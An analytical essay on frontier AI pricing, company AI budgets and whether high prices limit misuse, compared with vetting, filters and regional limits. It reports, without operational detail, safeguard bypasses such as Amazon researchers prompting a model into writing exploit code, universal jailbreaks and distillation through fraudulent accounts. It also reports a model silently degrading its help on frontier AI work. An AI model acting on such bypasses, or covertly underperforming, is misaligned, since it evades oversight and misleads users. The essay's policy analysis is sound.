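Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models accounted for 80 percent of tokens and over 95 percent of revenue in their OpenRouter data, at about six times the price of open-weight models. They estimated that customers would have saved $104 million to $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025, or 57 to 80 percent of the spending there, if they had switched from a closed model to an open-weight one whenever the latter was both cheaper and better on benchmarks.

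Scaling the OpenRouter figure up to the whole market for API access gives a preferred estimate of $24.8 billion, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. This total is much less certain than the OpenRouter figure, because OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of that market and the developers who use it may not buy models the way a bank or a hospital does.

The calculation also assumes that benchmark scores capture everything customers care about. Nagle and Yue suggest that customers may stay because of switching costs, brand loyalty, trust or reluctance to use foreign models, but they could not separate these reasons. Switching should be technically easy on OpenRouter, which connects developers to every model in the same way, but testing a new model can still be expensive. A small firm that spends $10,000 a year on tokens might save $7,000 by switching, then spend as much on an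 engineer's time checking that its product still works. A firm that spends $10 million would recover that cost in a day, so its reasons for staying are more likely to be reliability, security or a difference in quality that benchmarks miss.

Most of the possible savings from switching to open-weight models are probably below the flagship level. No open-weight model can be both cheaper and better on a benchmark than the closed model with the highest score. Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models usually matched the best closed ones within three to six months, in some cases perhaps partly because their developers trained on closed models' outputs. Customers who still use an older closed model after that could save by switching.

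Smolin told TSE that his theory with Bergemann and Bonatti predicts that when a cheap open-weight model appears, users who place a low value on AI switch to it, while those who place a high value on AI keep paying for the closed model. The closed model's seller then lowers its prices for people in the middle, who might otherwise leave or divide their work between the two.

Uber's experience in 2026 suggests that the division also exists within individual companies. As a very heavy user of AI, Uber should be among the customers that stay, yet its chief technology officer listed experiments with open-weight models among the reasons its AI bills had come under control, according to *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026). The company sends small tasks to cheaper models and weighs cost against ability when choosing a model for each of the others. It can therefore be a high-value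 customer only for its hardest work.

Cursor has gone further by building Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's model, so American programmers who choose Composer are indirectly using a Chinese model, and some may not know it. Mills does not say whose models Uber tried, and two companies are too few to show how common such moves are, but they do show that some American firms able to pay for flagship models also look for cheaper ones.

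### A few customers pay most of the bill

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from a small number of organisations. Enterprise customers who pay for what they use provided $13.1 billion of its $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In April, over 1,000 customers were spending at a rate of more than $1 million a year (Morningstar, *How Anthropic makes money*).

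According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 30. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers paid the rest. That averages roughly $2.2 million per large customer and $230 per small one.

These figures understate how many people benefit from the spending. Some of the largest customers are software companies that build products on Claude, so a single account can serve many users. The $230 is also an average over a year in which many customers had just joined, so it understates what they pay over a full year.

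Spending per employee is just as uneven. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, cites figures from Ramp, which provides company payment cards and expense software.

| Firm's position among Ramp's customers | AI spending per employee per year |
|---|---|
| Median | $136 |
| 90th percentile | About $7,300 |
| 99th percentile | Almost $90,000 |

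A firm at the 99th percentile spends over 600 times as much per employee as the median firm. Ramp's customers are unusually keen on technology, and Huang and colleagues estimate that the median Fortune 500 company spends well below $100 per employee. At $136 a year per employee, a firm could buy a $20 monthly plan for just over half its staff.

High spending did not always mean valuable work. An employee at Meta built a dashboard that ranked the 250 heaviest users, and some people left agents doing research for hours just to raise their rank. Meta employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and one person used about 280 billion. Even if all of that person's tokens had been cache reads at Opus's rate of 50 cents per million, they would have cost $140,000. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) describes an employee at another business who spent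 over $150,000 in a month.

The rule that a task must be worth its cost fails in such cases because the person choosing the task does not pay for it. Staff at Meta paid nothing for tokens and gained status by using more, so they had a reason to run tasks of no value to the company. Huang and colleagues blame poor incentives and weak oversight at Meta and Uber, and argue that news reports made the problem look more widespread than it was. They spoke to more than 50 companies, some of them at an industry conference, and SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of AI spending to investors. Still, half of Ramp's customers spent $136 or less per employee, so uncontrolled use can't have been the norm.

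### How companies ration the best models

Uber used up its annual budget for Claude Code and Codex in four months, then set a limit of $1,500 a month. Huang and colleagues describe this as a limit per employee, but *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？* (江瀚视野, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it applied to each tool separately, which would let someone who used both Claude Code and Cursor spend $3,000 a month. Staff could ask for more in either case.

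By June other large companies were also setting limits. Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, reported them at Meta and AT&T, and said Amazon had dropped its own ranking of staff by AI use. Huang and colleagues found no agreement on how much an employee should be able to spend on AI.

| Company | Monthly budget per employee |
|---|---|
| Global travel-technology company | $200 for most staff, up to tens of thousands for some |
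| US aerospace and defence manufacturer | $250 |
| Large pharmaceutical company | $500 |
| Cybersecurity company | $800 for junior staff, $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff |
| Workday and Stripe | About $2,000 |

A deep programming task on Fable 5.2 costs $27, so a monthly budget of $250 pays for nine and one of $2,000 pays for 74. Some of the aerospace company's heaviest users spent their $250 in four days, but most employees at most firms spent far less than their limit. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers spend an average of $150 to $250 a month on Claude Code, and only a tenth of users spend more than $30 a day.

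Employers also limit which models their staff can use. The aerospace company switched off Opus 4.8 and its fast mode for everyone, partly because managers feared that staff would automate work such as writing emails. The travel company changed its default from Opus to Sonnet but let staff switch back. A programmer with an unusually hard problem can therefore still use the better model at the travel company but not at the aerospace company, however valuable the solution would be.

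A large US airline comes closer to matching spending with value by setting each project's token budget as a share of the revenue it expects the project to bring in. The method suits commercial work, but a project that improves safety or saves customers time might bring in no revenue and so get very little budget.

Employees respond to a budget by moving work to tools their employer doesn't meter. At firms that subscribe to Microsoft 365, some draft their ideas in the standard Copilot chatbot, which doesn't count towards the budget, and save their tokens for Claude or Codex. In much of the financial industry, staff have only Microsoft's tools. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the industry's slow adoption of AI, so cheaper flagship models might make little difference there.

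Uber's results suggest that a budget can change how a company uses AI without reducing how much it uses. Uber made 9.4 times as many weekly requests to AI agents in August as in February, while its total spending had stayed level since April. The cost per thousand requests to the same model had fallen nearly 34 percent from its peak. Better management of stored text and shorter sessions can explain that part of the saving, but sending small tasks to cheaper models can't, because the model was the same.

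Uber limited interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens, showed engineers the running cost and kept cached text for an hour instead of five minutes. Engineers often left a session idle for more than five minutes, and the model then had to process the session's history again. Processing 400,000 tokens on Opus costs $2 as fresh input, compared with 20 cents from the cache. Much of the waste was therefore unrelated to whether a task needed a good model.

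### Who pays as an individual

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a breakdown of its subscribers by income. The closest evidence is a survey Anthropic began in April 2026, which linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. About 30 percent of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4 percent of American workers, and 23 percent were managers, compared with 7 percent. Few worked in transport, food service or construction.

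The survey isn't a sample of subscribers. It left out people with fewer than five sessions in the period studied, and programmers may have been more willing to answer. But computing and mathematical work makes up a similar share of Claude's use, so the prominence of programmers is probably real. The figure for managers is harder to check, because management tasks account for only 4 percent of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for other kinds of work. Both groups tend to be well paid and to have employers who might cover the cost.

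New users are bringing a wider range of tasks. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent of conversations on Claude.ai. The average hourly wage associated with tasks there fell from $49.30 to $47.90, while it has risen on the API since Anthropic's first report. Anthropic attributes the change on Claude.ai partly to casual newcomers, who ask about sport, products and home repairs.

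A falling average wage does not mean that people benefit less from each conversation. At weekends, when personal use is highest, people more often ask medical questions and seek emotional support. These uses are unpaid, so a measure based on wages captures almost none of what a good answer is worth to them.

Use in poorer countries is another reason not to assume that people who spend little on AI have little need for it. Claude has fewer users per person there, but Anthropic found that their work is in some cases more complex than that of users in rich countries, because technically skilled early adopters still make up much of the user base. The people priced out may include others with equally demanding work, but Claude's records cover only its users, so they cannot show how many.

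There is little evidence on small firms. In August 2025, 9.7 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. Most American firms are small, so that figure mainly describes small ones. A quarter of firms in the information sector used AI, about ten times the share in hotels and restaurants. Price alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because a restaurant can buy the same $20 plan as a software company. The survey counted any kind of AI, so the share of firms using a flagship model was presumably lower.

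The terms that AI companies offer academics and charities are better documented than how these groups use them. Anthropic's nonprofit discount applies to Team and Enterprise plans, so someone who works alone for a small cause and buys an individual plan doesn't get it. OpenAI's free Business seats are for approved life-science laboratories at American universities, so a historian at one of those universities or a biologist at a university in Kenya needs other funding. Even those who get a free standard seat can send GPT-6 Astra very few messages in ordinary chat.

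## Whether price works as a control on deployment

Some of the people who can't afford a flagship model would have used it to do harm. A high price might therefore act as a deployment control, which is a measure that limits who can use a model, or for what, in order to reduce harm. The argument needs four premises:

1. Some serious harms require the most capable models.
2. A high price reduces the number of people who can reach those models.
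3. Keeping would-be misusers out does more good than keeping defenders and researchers out does harm.
4. No cheap substitute undoes the effect.

High running costs could slow deployment even if no company raises prices for the sake of safety. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) makes the best published case for this, based on the expense of running models that reason at length. If a new model needs 100 times as much computation for each task, its developer can run only 1 percent as many tasks on the day it is ready. The first AI systems to match people at a job might also cost more than the people do. Researchers could then study these systems, and governments could see them demonstrated, before they had much effect on the world.

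### Which harms need the best model

A lot of misuse doesn't require expensive use of a model. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured the cost of having five language models write scam emails tailored to their targets. At API prices, an email cost between 0.2 and 0.4 cents, and less than one cent even in the most expensive setting. If prices rose a hundredfold, an email would still cost less than a dollar.

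Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-tested software is much harder. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 as better at this than all but the most skilled human experts. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that the earlier Mythos Preview had found a flaw that went unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In biology, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic took this as a sign of both medical promise and danger. Developers gain when people think their models are powerful, but these companies also turn away business because of such findings.

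One famous case required much less capability than it first seemed to. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders can buy the same models and repeat the test. The first premise holds for some kinds of cyberattack and biological research, but not for most everyday fraud.

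### A fraud and a student

Price keeps people away from the best models. Ord pointed out in early 2025 that OpenAI already charged ten times as much for the version of its model that reasoned longest, whereas everyone had previously been able to get the same quality of help for about a dollar a day. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running the best-performing model on standard tests was growing by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, and warned that access might concentrate among people with large budgets. But high prices are probably less of a barrier to someone who expects to profit from misuse than to a student.

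Suppose a fraud has a 2 percent chance of bringing in $50,000, so each attempt has an expected gain of $1,000. An attempt that takes 5 million output tokens costs $250 at $50 per million. The price would have to quadruple, to $200 per million, to remove the gain. A student with $20 who needs the same 5 million tokens for a research project can't afford them above $4 per million. Any price between $4 and $200 excludes the student and leaves the fraud worth attempting.

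The calculation slightly understates how much price deters fraud, because it ignores bad luck. A fraudster with $5,000 can afford twenty attempts and has a 67 percent chance of failing at all of them, which might deter an amateur, though not one paying with a stolen card.

Organised criminals can afford a run of failed attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a ransomware group of ten people who make 200 attempts a year, succeed in 6.4 percent of them and collect $165,000 each time. The expected ransom is about $2.1 million a year, or $10,560 per attempt. If each attempt also used $250 worth of tokens, the group would spend $50,000 a year on AI. It would pay its ransomware supplier roughly eight times as much in commission, at the 20 percent rate cited in the study. These are estimates about a hypothetical group, but token prices would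 have to rise about fortyfold before spending on tokens equalled the expected ransom.

People who want to cause damage for its own sake don't weigh the price against an expected gain, so price stops them only if they can't afford it. Someone with $10,000 in savings could buy 200 million output tokens at Fable 5's launch price. A price high enough to stop that person would also stop graduate students at most universities.

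### Who else the price keeps out

Whether the exclusion is worthwhile depends on how many legitimate users and misusers the price keeps out, and on how much harm the misusers would have done. Suppose a higher price keeps out 10,000 people, one of whom would have misused the model, and each of the others loses $100 worth of benefit. The higher price does more good than harm only if excluding the one misuser prevents more than about $1 million of expected damage. Preventing the $50,000 fraud once would not be enough, but stopping someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe might be. The third premise is therefore most plausible for the rarest and worst harms, although nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many would-be misusers a given price excludes.

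People with a legitimate need for dangerous capabilities are easier to find, and price does affect them. *Anthropic's Mythos finds far more vulnerabilities but drives sharply higher scanning costs* (Chang, 2026) reports that Mythos identified about five times as many critical flaws as existing scanners in early company trials, but the token bills were high enough that companies had to rethink their budgets and how they used the model. These were approved organisations using Mythos for defence. A water utility or a volunteer who maintains free software has far less to spend than they do.

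An attacker also needs only one working flaw and can stop after finding it, while a defender has to check everything. If checking one program costs $250, a firm with 1,000 programs has to spend $250,000. Higher token prices can therefore raise a defender's costs much more than an attacker's.

### Cheap substitutes

Someone who can't afford to misuse a flagship model may be able to use an open-weight model instead. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that open-weight models were about six months behind the best closed ones at finding software flaws. Once they caught up, he expected criminals to be able to find and exploit flaws at minimal cost and without leaving traces for the police.

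Extra computation can close part of the gap sooner. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes how a small open-weight model in Alibaba's Qwen family matched OpenAI's much larger o3-mini after researchers found a better way to use more computation on each question. It concludes that misusers may turn to open-weight models and so not need to bypass a closed model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that falling running costs speed up the unsupervised use of such models, and that people can weaken their safeguards through further training.

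Ord draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same trend. If a model performs well only when it reasons at great length, anyone who downloads or steals it still has to pay for the reasoning. Both accounts can be right, depending on the task. If a somewhat weaker open-weight model costs a tenth as much per token as a flagship but needs ten times as many tokens for a job, the two cost the same. If it needs 100 times as many, it costs ten times as much as the flagship, and the weaker model can't do some jobs however long it runs. The fourth premise can therefore hold for the hardest tasks, though probably for months rather than years.

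Substitutes also come from the leading companies themselves. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 67.6 percent on a set of simulated cyberattacks. Mythos 5.1, which only approved organisations could use, had scored 61.7 percent. Opus is available on a $20 plan, so a control based on price would have stopped working when Opus 5.5 was released. Anthropic instead requires security teams to apply for Opus 5.5's advanced cyber abilities, as they do for Mythos.

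### One model, one price, two kinds of access

The clearest evidence about what controls access comes from three of Anthropic's releases in 2026.

| Release | List price, input / output | Who could use it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | $25 / $125 | Approved organisations | Not yet strong enough for general release |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | $10 / $50 | The general public | Filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and copying |
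| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | $10 / $50 | Approved organisations | Filters lifted in some areas |

Mythos Preview was expensive, but Anthropic relied on approval rather than price to keep misusers away. It refused unapproved buyers whatever they offered to pay, and subsidised approved ones. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names the launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and says that over 40 other organisations responsible for critical software also had access. On top of the usage credits of up to $100 million, Anthropic committed $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It later extended the project to about 150 more organisations. Spread evenly over 200 organisations, the full $100 million in credits would come to $500,000 each, enough for 4 billion output tokens at the April price.

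In June the price difference disappeared. Anthropic (2026) describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as "two configurations" of one new model, and both cost the same per token. Someone who asked Fable to help with a cyberattack would normally get an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8, while an approved security team could put a similar request to Mythos 5 and get the full model's help. The 5.2 versions keep this arrangement and also share a single price.

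The timing also suggests that Anthropic was not relying on price to keep the model away from attackers. In April it said it would release a model of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. It did so in June and cut the price by 60 percent the same day. If price had been one of its controls, Anthropic would have been giving it up just as it opened the model to the public.

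This comparison can't show how much misuse a different price would have caused or prevented, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same. If Anthropic had sold Fable 5 for 50 cents per million output tokens, many more people might have tried to get round the filters. The releases do show that Anthropic used vetting and filters to decide who could do dangerous work with its best model, and kept doing so when the price changed.

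The filters also put a burden on attackers, who have to do skilled work and lose accounts when Anthropic closes them. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards across a range of harmful tasks. It therefore tries to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. In over 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. A student who wants help with an essay doesn't face this burden, so the filters target misuse far better than a high token price does.

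### What OpenAI charges defenders

Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, also combines strict approval with financial help. According to CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*, it began with three tiers: GPT-5.5 for general use, the same model with fewer restrictions for trusted security teams, and a more specialised version. In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into Daybreak Blue, which gives approved defenders its general models without some of the usual filters, and Daybreak Red, which gives them its specialised cyber models.

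OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed a set of advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login system, at each tier. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them in its ordinary form and 2 percent under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95 percent. OpenAI says it controls access through identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal declarations, and it does not list price among these controls. Since September, it has required individual users to have a physical security key.

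In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to make Daybreak cheaper for defenders with little money, including water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments and community banks. The programme is meant to run for six months. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* noted that OpenAI announced it on the day it launched GPT-6 Astra, which it classifies as Critical for cyber capability under its own safety framework. By the announcement, 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had approval, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

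The $1 billion overstates what OpenAI will spend. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that it is credit for OpenAI's own products. If all of it were credit at list prices and OpenAI's margin were 75 percent, the marginal serving cost would be $250 million. The credit is also a good way to win customers, since a utility that builds its security work around Daybreak may keep paying once the credit runs out.

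Still, a company would have little reason to offer these credits if price excluded only people it wanted to keep out. OpenAI also treats funding and access as separate decisions. Its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that submitting the form guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

Some of OpenAI's prices seem to rise with risk, but they can do little to keep criminals away because buyers must already have passed OpenAI's checks. OpenAI offers verified government bodies Daybreak Blue at half the standard commercial price but charges them the full price for the more dangerous Daybreak Red. The doubled token rate for GPT-6 Cyber fits the same pattern. OpenAI may charge more because a specialised model with few buyers costs more to provide, or because its buyers are willing to pay more. Google adds no surcharge for its permissive cyber model, which suggests that a higher price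 isn't necessary for selling such models safely.

### The June suspension

Fable 5 was not available at any price for almost three weeks in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived on June 12, three days after the launch. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

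Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, though less capable Claude models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. It had paying customers' billing details, but a card number doesn't establish citizenship. The case shows that a control can shut out many legitimate users when it targets something the seller can't observe.

Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, returned first because its users had already passed a check. The government let Anthropic restore it to over 100 American companies and federal agencies on June 26 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and the public got Fable 5 back on July 1. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests.

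The government's conditions for lifting the controls did not involve price either, and Fable 5 came back at the same price. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on rules for releasing these and future models, and report malicious use. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. In the same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed its public launch.

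### Scarcity or intent

Neither company appears to have said that it set a price to prevent misuse, and no official seems to have asked either company to do so. The companies' explanations concern cost and capacity. A draft announcement that leaked before the April launch called Mythos "very expensive to serve" and said that Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release, according to *What Is Claude Mythos?*, a blog post by WaveSpeedAI, which sells access to AI models. Anthropic gave similar reasons for limiting Fable 5 in its subscription plans.

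When Anthropic cut the price in June, it presented the launch as a step towards bringing advanced AI to as many users as possible, "as quickly and as safely as we can". The lower price served the aim of reaching users quickly, and Anthropic said in the announcement that it was relying on safeguards for safety.

Public statements are imperfect evidence of motive, because a company might like that a high price slows the spread of a risky model and see no benefit in saying so. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that Anthropic's actions make commercial sense and that the company is unusual mainly in how it justifies them. On that view, restricting Mythos while chips were scarce and selling Fable to the public later would make sense with or without a concern for safety. Commercial and safety motives would have led to different decisions only if Anthropic could have served everyone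 profitably in April, and the leaked draft suggests that it could not.

A company's intent in setting a price matters when conditions change. A company that uses price as a safety control should raise it, or at least hold it steady, as a model becomes more dangerous. In November, Anthropic instead charged 20 percent less per token for Mythos 5.2 than for Mythos 5.1, even though the newer model scored 76.3 percent on a test of simulated cyberattacks, up from 61.7 percent. Any protection that comes from scarcity lasts only until the seller gets more chips or a rival cuts its price.

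### What price does contribute

A high price can limit misuse even if it wasn't set for that purpose. It reduces the number of attempts a person with a fixed budget can make. An attacker with $100,000 can make 4,000 attempts at $25 each, but only 400 at $250. A high price also makes some targets unprofitable. If the fraud described earlier could bring in only $10,000 from a particular victim, its expected gain would be $200, less than the $250 it costs, so the fraudster would have no reason to try. A high price therefore offers some protection to people with little to steal, as long as the fraud needs a flagship model.

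A high price can also slow use of a model in the first weeks after its release, when developers know least about how people will misuse it. Ord's argument applies here, because a model that is expensive to run can take on fewer tasks at first. But the people willing to pay most get access on the first day, and they may include well-funded attackers. Project Glasswing's delay was better targeted. From April to June, defenders could use a Mythos-class model to find and repair flaws, while the public had no access to one at any price.

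Charging also links use to a payment method. Shared payment methods were one of the patterns that helped Anthropic connect accounts that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was using to copy Claude's abilities. But a card on file identifies a customer as well at $1 a month as at $200, and stolen cards and resellers weaken the link at any price.

Price might seem to affect distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, more than any other misuse, because it takes so many requests. Leading companies distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids customers from distilling its models to build competing ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax.

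If each exchange had 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, the whole collection would cost about $1.8 million at Fable 5's launch price and $4.4 million at Mythos Preview's. An academic group could not pay either sum, but a company that trains large models could, and even the higher sum would be small beside the cost of developing the same abilities from scratch. Cheap subscriptions could lower the bill. Very low prices may make matters worse, since Anthropic names educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up programmes as the most common routes for setting up fraudulent accounts, and such schemes often offer discounts or free credit.

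Usage limits are a bigger obstacle than price here. The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. If Anthropic had capped each account at 100, the three companies would have needed 160,000 accounts, each of which had to pass its checks. One reseller network already ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, so a limit only works well if opening an account is difficult. Anthropic says it is responding with better detection, information sharing with other companies, stricter verification and changes that make Claude's answers less useful for training. Fable 5 also has a filter for copying that passes suspicious requests to a weaker model. Anthropic is the source of the accusations and competes with all three companies, but its remedies still show what it expects to work.

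### Price beside the other controls

A control can fail by missing the people it is for or by burdening everyone else. It can also be hard to challenge.

| Control | What decides who gets through | Main cost to legitimate users | What a refused user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High price | Ability to pay | People with small budgets lose access for all purposes | Find money, or apply for a discount or credits |
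| Vetting | Identity, employer and stated purpose | Delay, paperwork and less privacy | Apply again, with no guarantee |
| Misuse filters | Content of the request | Weaker answers to some harmless questions | Rephrase, or apply for adjusted safeguards |
| Regional limits | Location or nationality | Everyone in the group loses access | Very little, short of a change in policy |

Vetting is a more targeted control than price because it is based on who the customer is and what they intend to do. But it favours large, established organisations. It can also fail if an approved employee misuses the model or someone steals an account, and OpenAI's security keys address only account theft.

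Filters are the only one of these controls that can block one request and allow the next from the same person. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's filters affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Some professions were affected much more, because Fable at first passed most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model. A biologist who had paid full price got little of what made Fable worth buying. Anthropic has since reduced false alarms in biology.

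Filtering can also involve keeping user data. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable traffic for 30 days to study attacks that develop over many requests, a policy it admits "carries real costs for us with customers". A high price requires no such records, so it is better for privacy than filters and vetting.

Regional limits are crude and easy to get round. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, yet the three companies it accused reached the model through resellers. A Chinese student who doesn't want to break Anthropic's terms is more likely to go without. The American order of June was cruder, since it shut out people in allied countries along with everyone else. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and took it as a reason for the European Union to develop its own AI.

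Price lists are public and customers notice when they change, but filters can be much less open. According to the documentation for Fable 5, quoted by Willison (2026), the model would become less effective, without notice to users, when they asked for help developing frontier AI models. After criticism, Anthropic apologised and promised to show users every time this happened. Willison also quotes its explanation that hidden safeguards had let it ship quickly with few false alarms, and that this was "the wrong tradeoff".

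A price is not accountable as a safety measure, even though it is public. Anthropic tests its filters, publishes their error rates, lets outside experts attack them, and can correct a filter that blocks too much. By contrast, nobody has set a target for how much misuse a price of $50 per million tokens should prevent, so nobody can say whether it has failed. A customer who can't afford the model also has no decision to appeal. Government orders can lack accountability too, since the June letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern behind it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company's view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

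A seller could combine price with filters by charging more for each suspicious request. If the charge started at one cent and doubled every time the filter flagged an account, the twenty-first flagged request would cost over $10,000. That would deter persistent attacks from a single account and cost most customers nothing. But the targeting would depend on the filter, and security researchers would pay the most unless they had approval. An attacker with 20,000 accounts could also make 20,000 suspicious requests at one cent each.

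## Whether access to the best models will widen or narrow

Access to the most dangerous abilities of AI models depends more on approval than on price, so cheaper tokens alone may not bring the best systems to more people. In May 2026, Anton Leicht argued in *Cut Off* that access to frontier AI would soon become scarce. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, and writes mainly about middle powers, which are countries with sizeable economies that don't build the leading models.

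### Why Leicht expects scarcity

Because every customer uses computing power, an AI company that is short of chips can serve one country more only by serving another less. Leicht concludes that a willing buyer has much less bargaining power with an AI company than with a software seller such as Microsoft.

Leicht accepts the usual reply that models keep getting cheaper to run, but says this makes last year's abilities cheap, not this year's. By 2027 the abilities of Claude Mythos might cost very little, while its successor could cost more than Mythos did.

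That matters only to people who need the newest model. *Import Imperatives*, by Leicht, argues that many will, because they compete with others who have it. High-frequency traders, for example, spend heavily to save microseconds because a slightly slower trader loses the deal. Leicht expects AI to make other industries more like this, and countries to need AI as good as their attackers'.

Security concerns narrow access further. Developers give a dangerous model to defenders first, and they tighten identity checks to stop competitors from training on its answers. If a rival can copy a model within six months, the developer has only that long to earn back the cost of the research. Governments may then use these access controls for other purposes, such as winning concessions in trade talks.

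Leicht predicted that a new model would go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to firms that pass strict checks. Everyone else would get it some months later, mostly through chatbots and coding tools with usage limits. Unlimited access would come only once the next model had begun the same staged release.

### What happened after May

But the Mythos class, Leicht's own example, cost 68 percent less per token in November than in April. Franzen reported that the 5.2 models also produce text up to 30 percent faster than the 5.1 versions. However, the best models on general sale from Anthropic and OpenAI cost more per token in December than their predecessors had in May.

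Companies rationed computing power, as Leicht predicted, by placing limits on Fable and pausing subscriptions. But the shortages were temporary, and OpenAI reopened its $200 plan within three weeks.

Rivals need the best model for some work, but not for most of it. If a bank's model finds 90 of the 100 flaws in its software and an attacker's finds 95, the attacker can use at least five that the bank missed. A translator with a slightly weaker model only has a little more to correct. Developers on OpenRouter mostly chose models well below the best available, which suggests that most work is more like translation. But their choices are weak evidence about contests such as cyberattacks, where a small difference can decide the outcome.

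The public's wait for new models became shorter over the year, contrary to what Leicht's sequence would suggest.

| Model | First approved outside customers | General release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos class | April 2026 | June 9, as Fable 5 | About two months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26 | By July 12 | At most 16 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | By mid-September | About two weeks at most |
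| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | November 9 | None |

The public versions have filters, so the shorter waits apply to ordinary work and not to hacking or dangerous biology. Vetted access to the cyber abilities widened too. Project Glasswing took in more organisations, and in October Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals. Every tier includes Mythos 5.1 and later models.

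Leicht's prediction about governments came true within weeks. In early June, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary process for vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order cutting off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed on June 12. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). By mid-July, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that officials dictated which companies could use new models.

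The June order also treated organisations that did similar work differently. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos kept the older Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. ENISA could not have kept its access by spending more.

The government lifted these restrictions within weeks. Access to the models that companies chose to sell was wider in December than in May, but foreign buyers had learned from the June order that they could lose it overnight.

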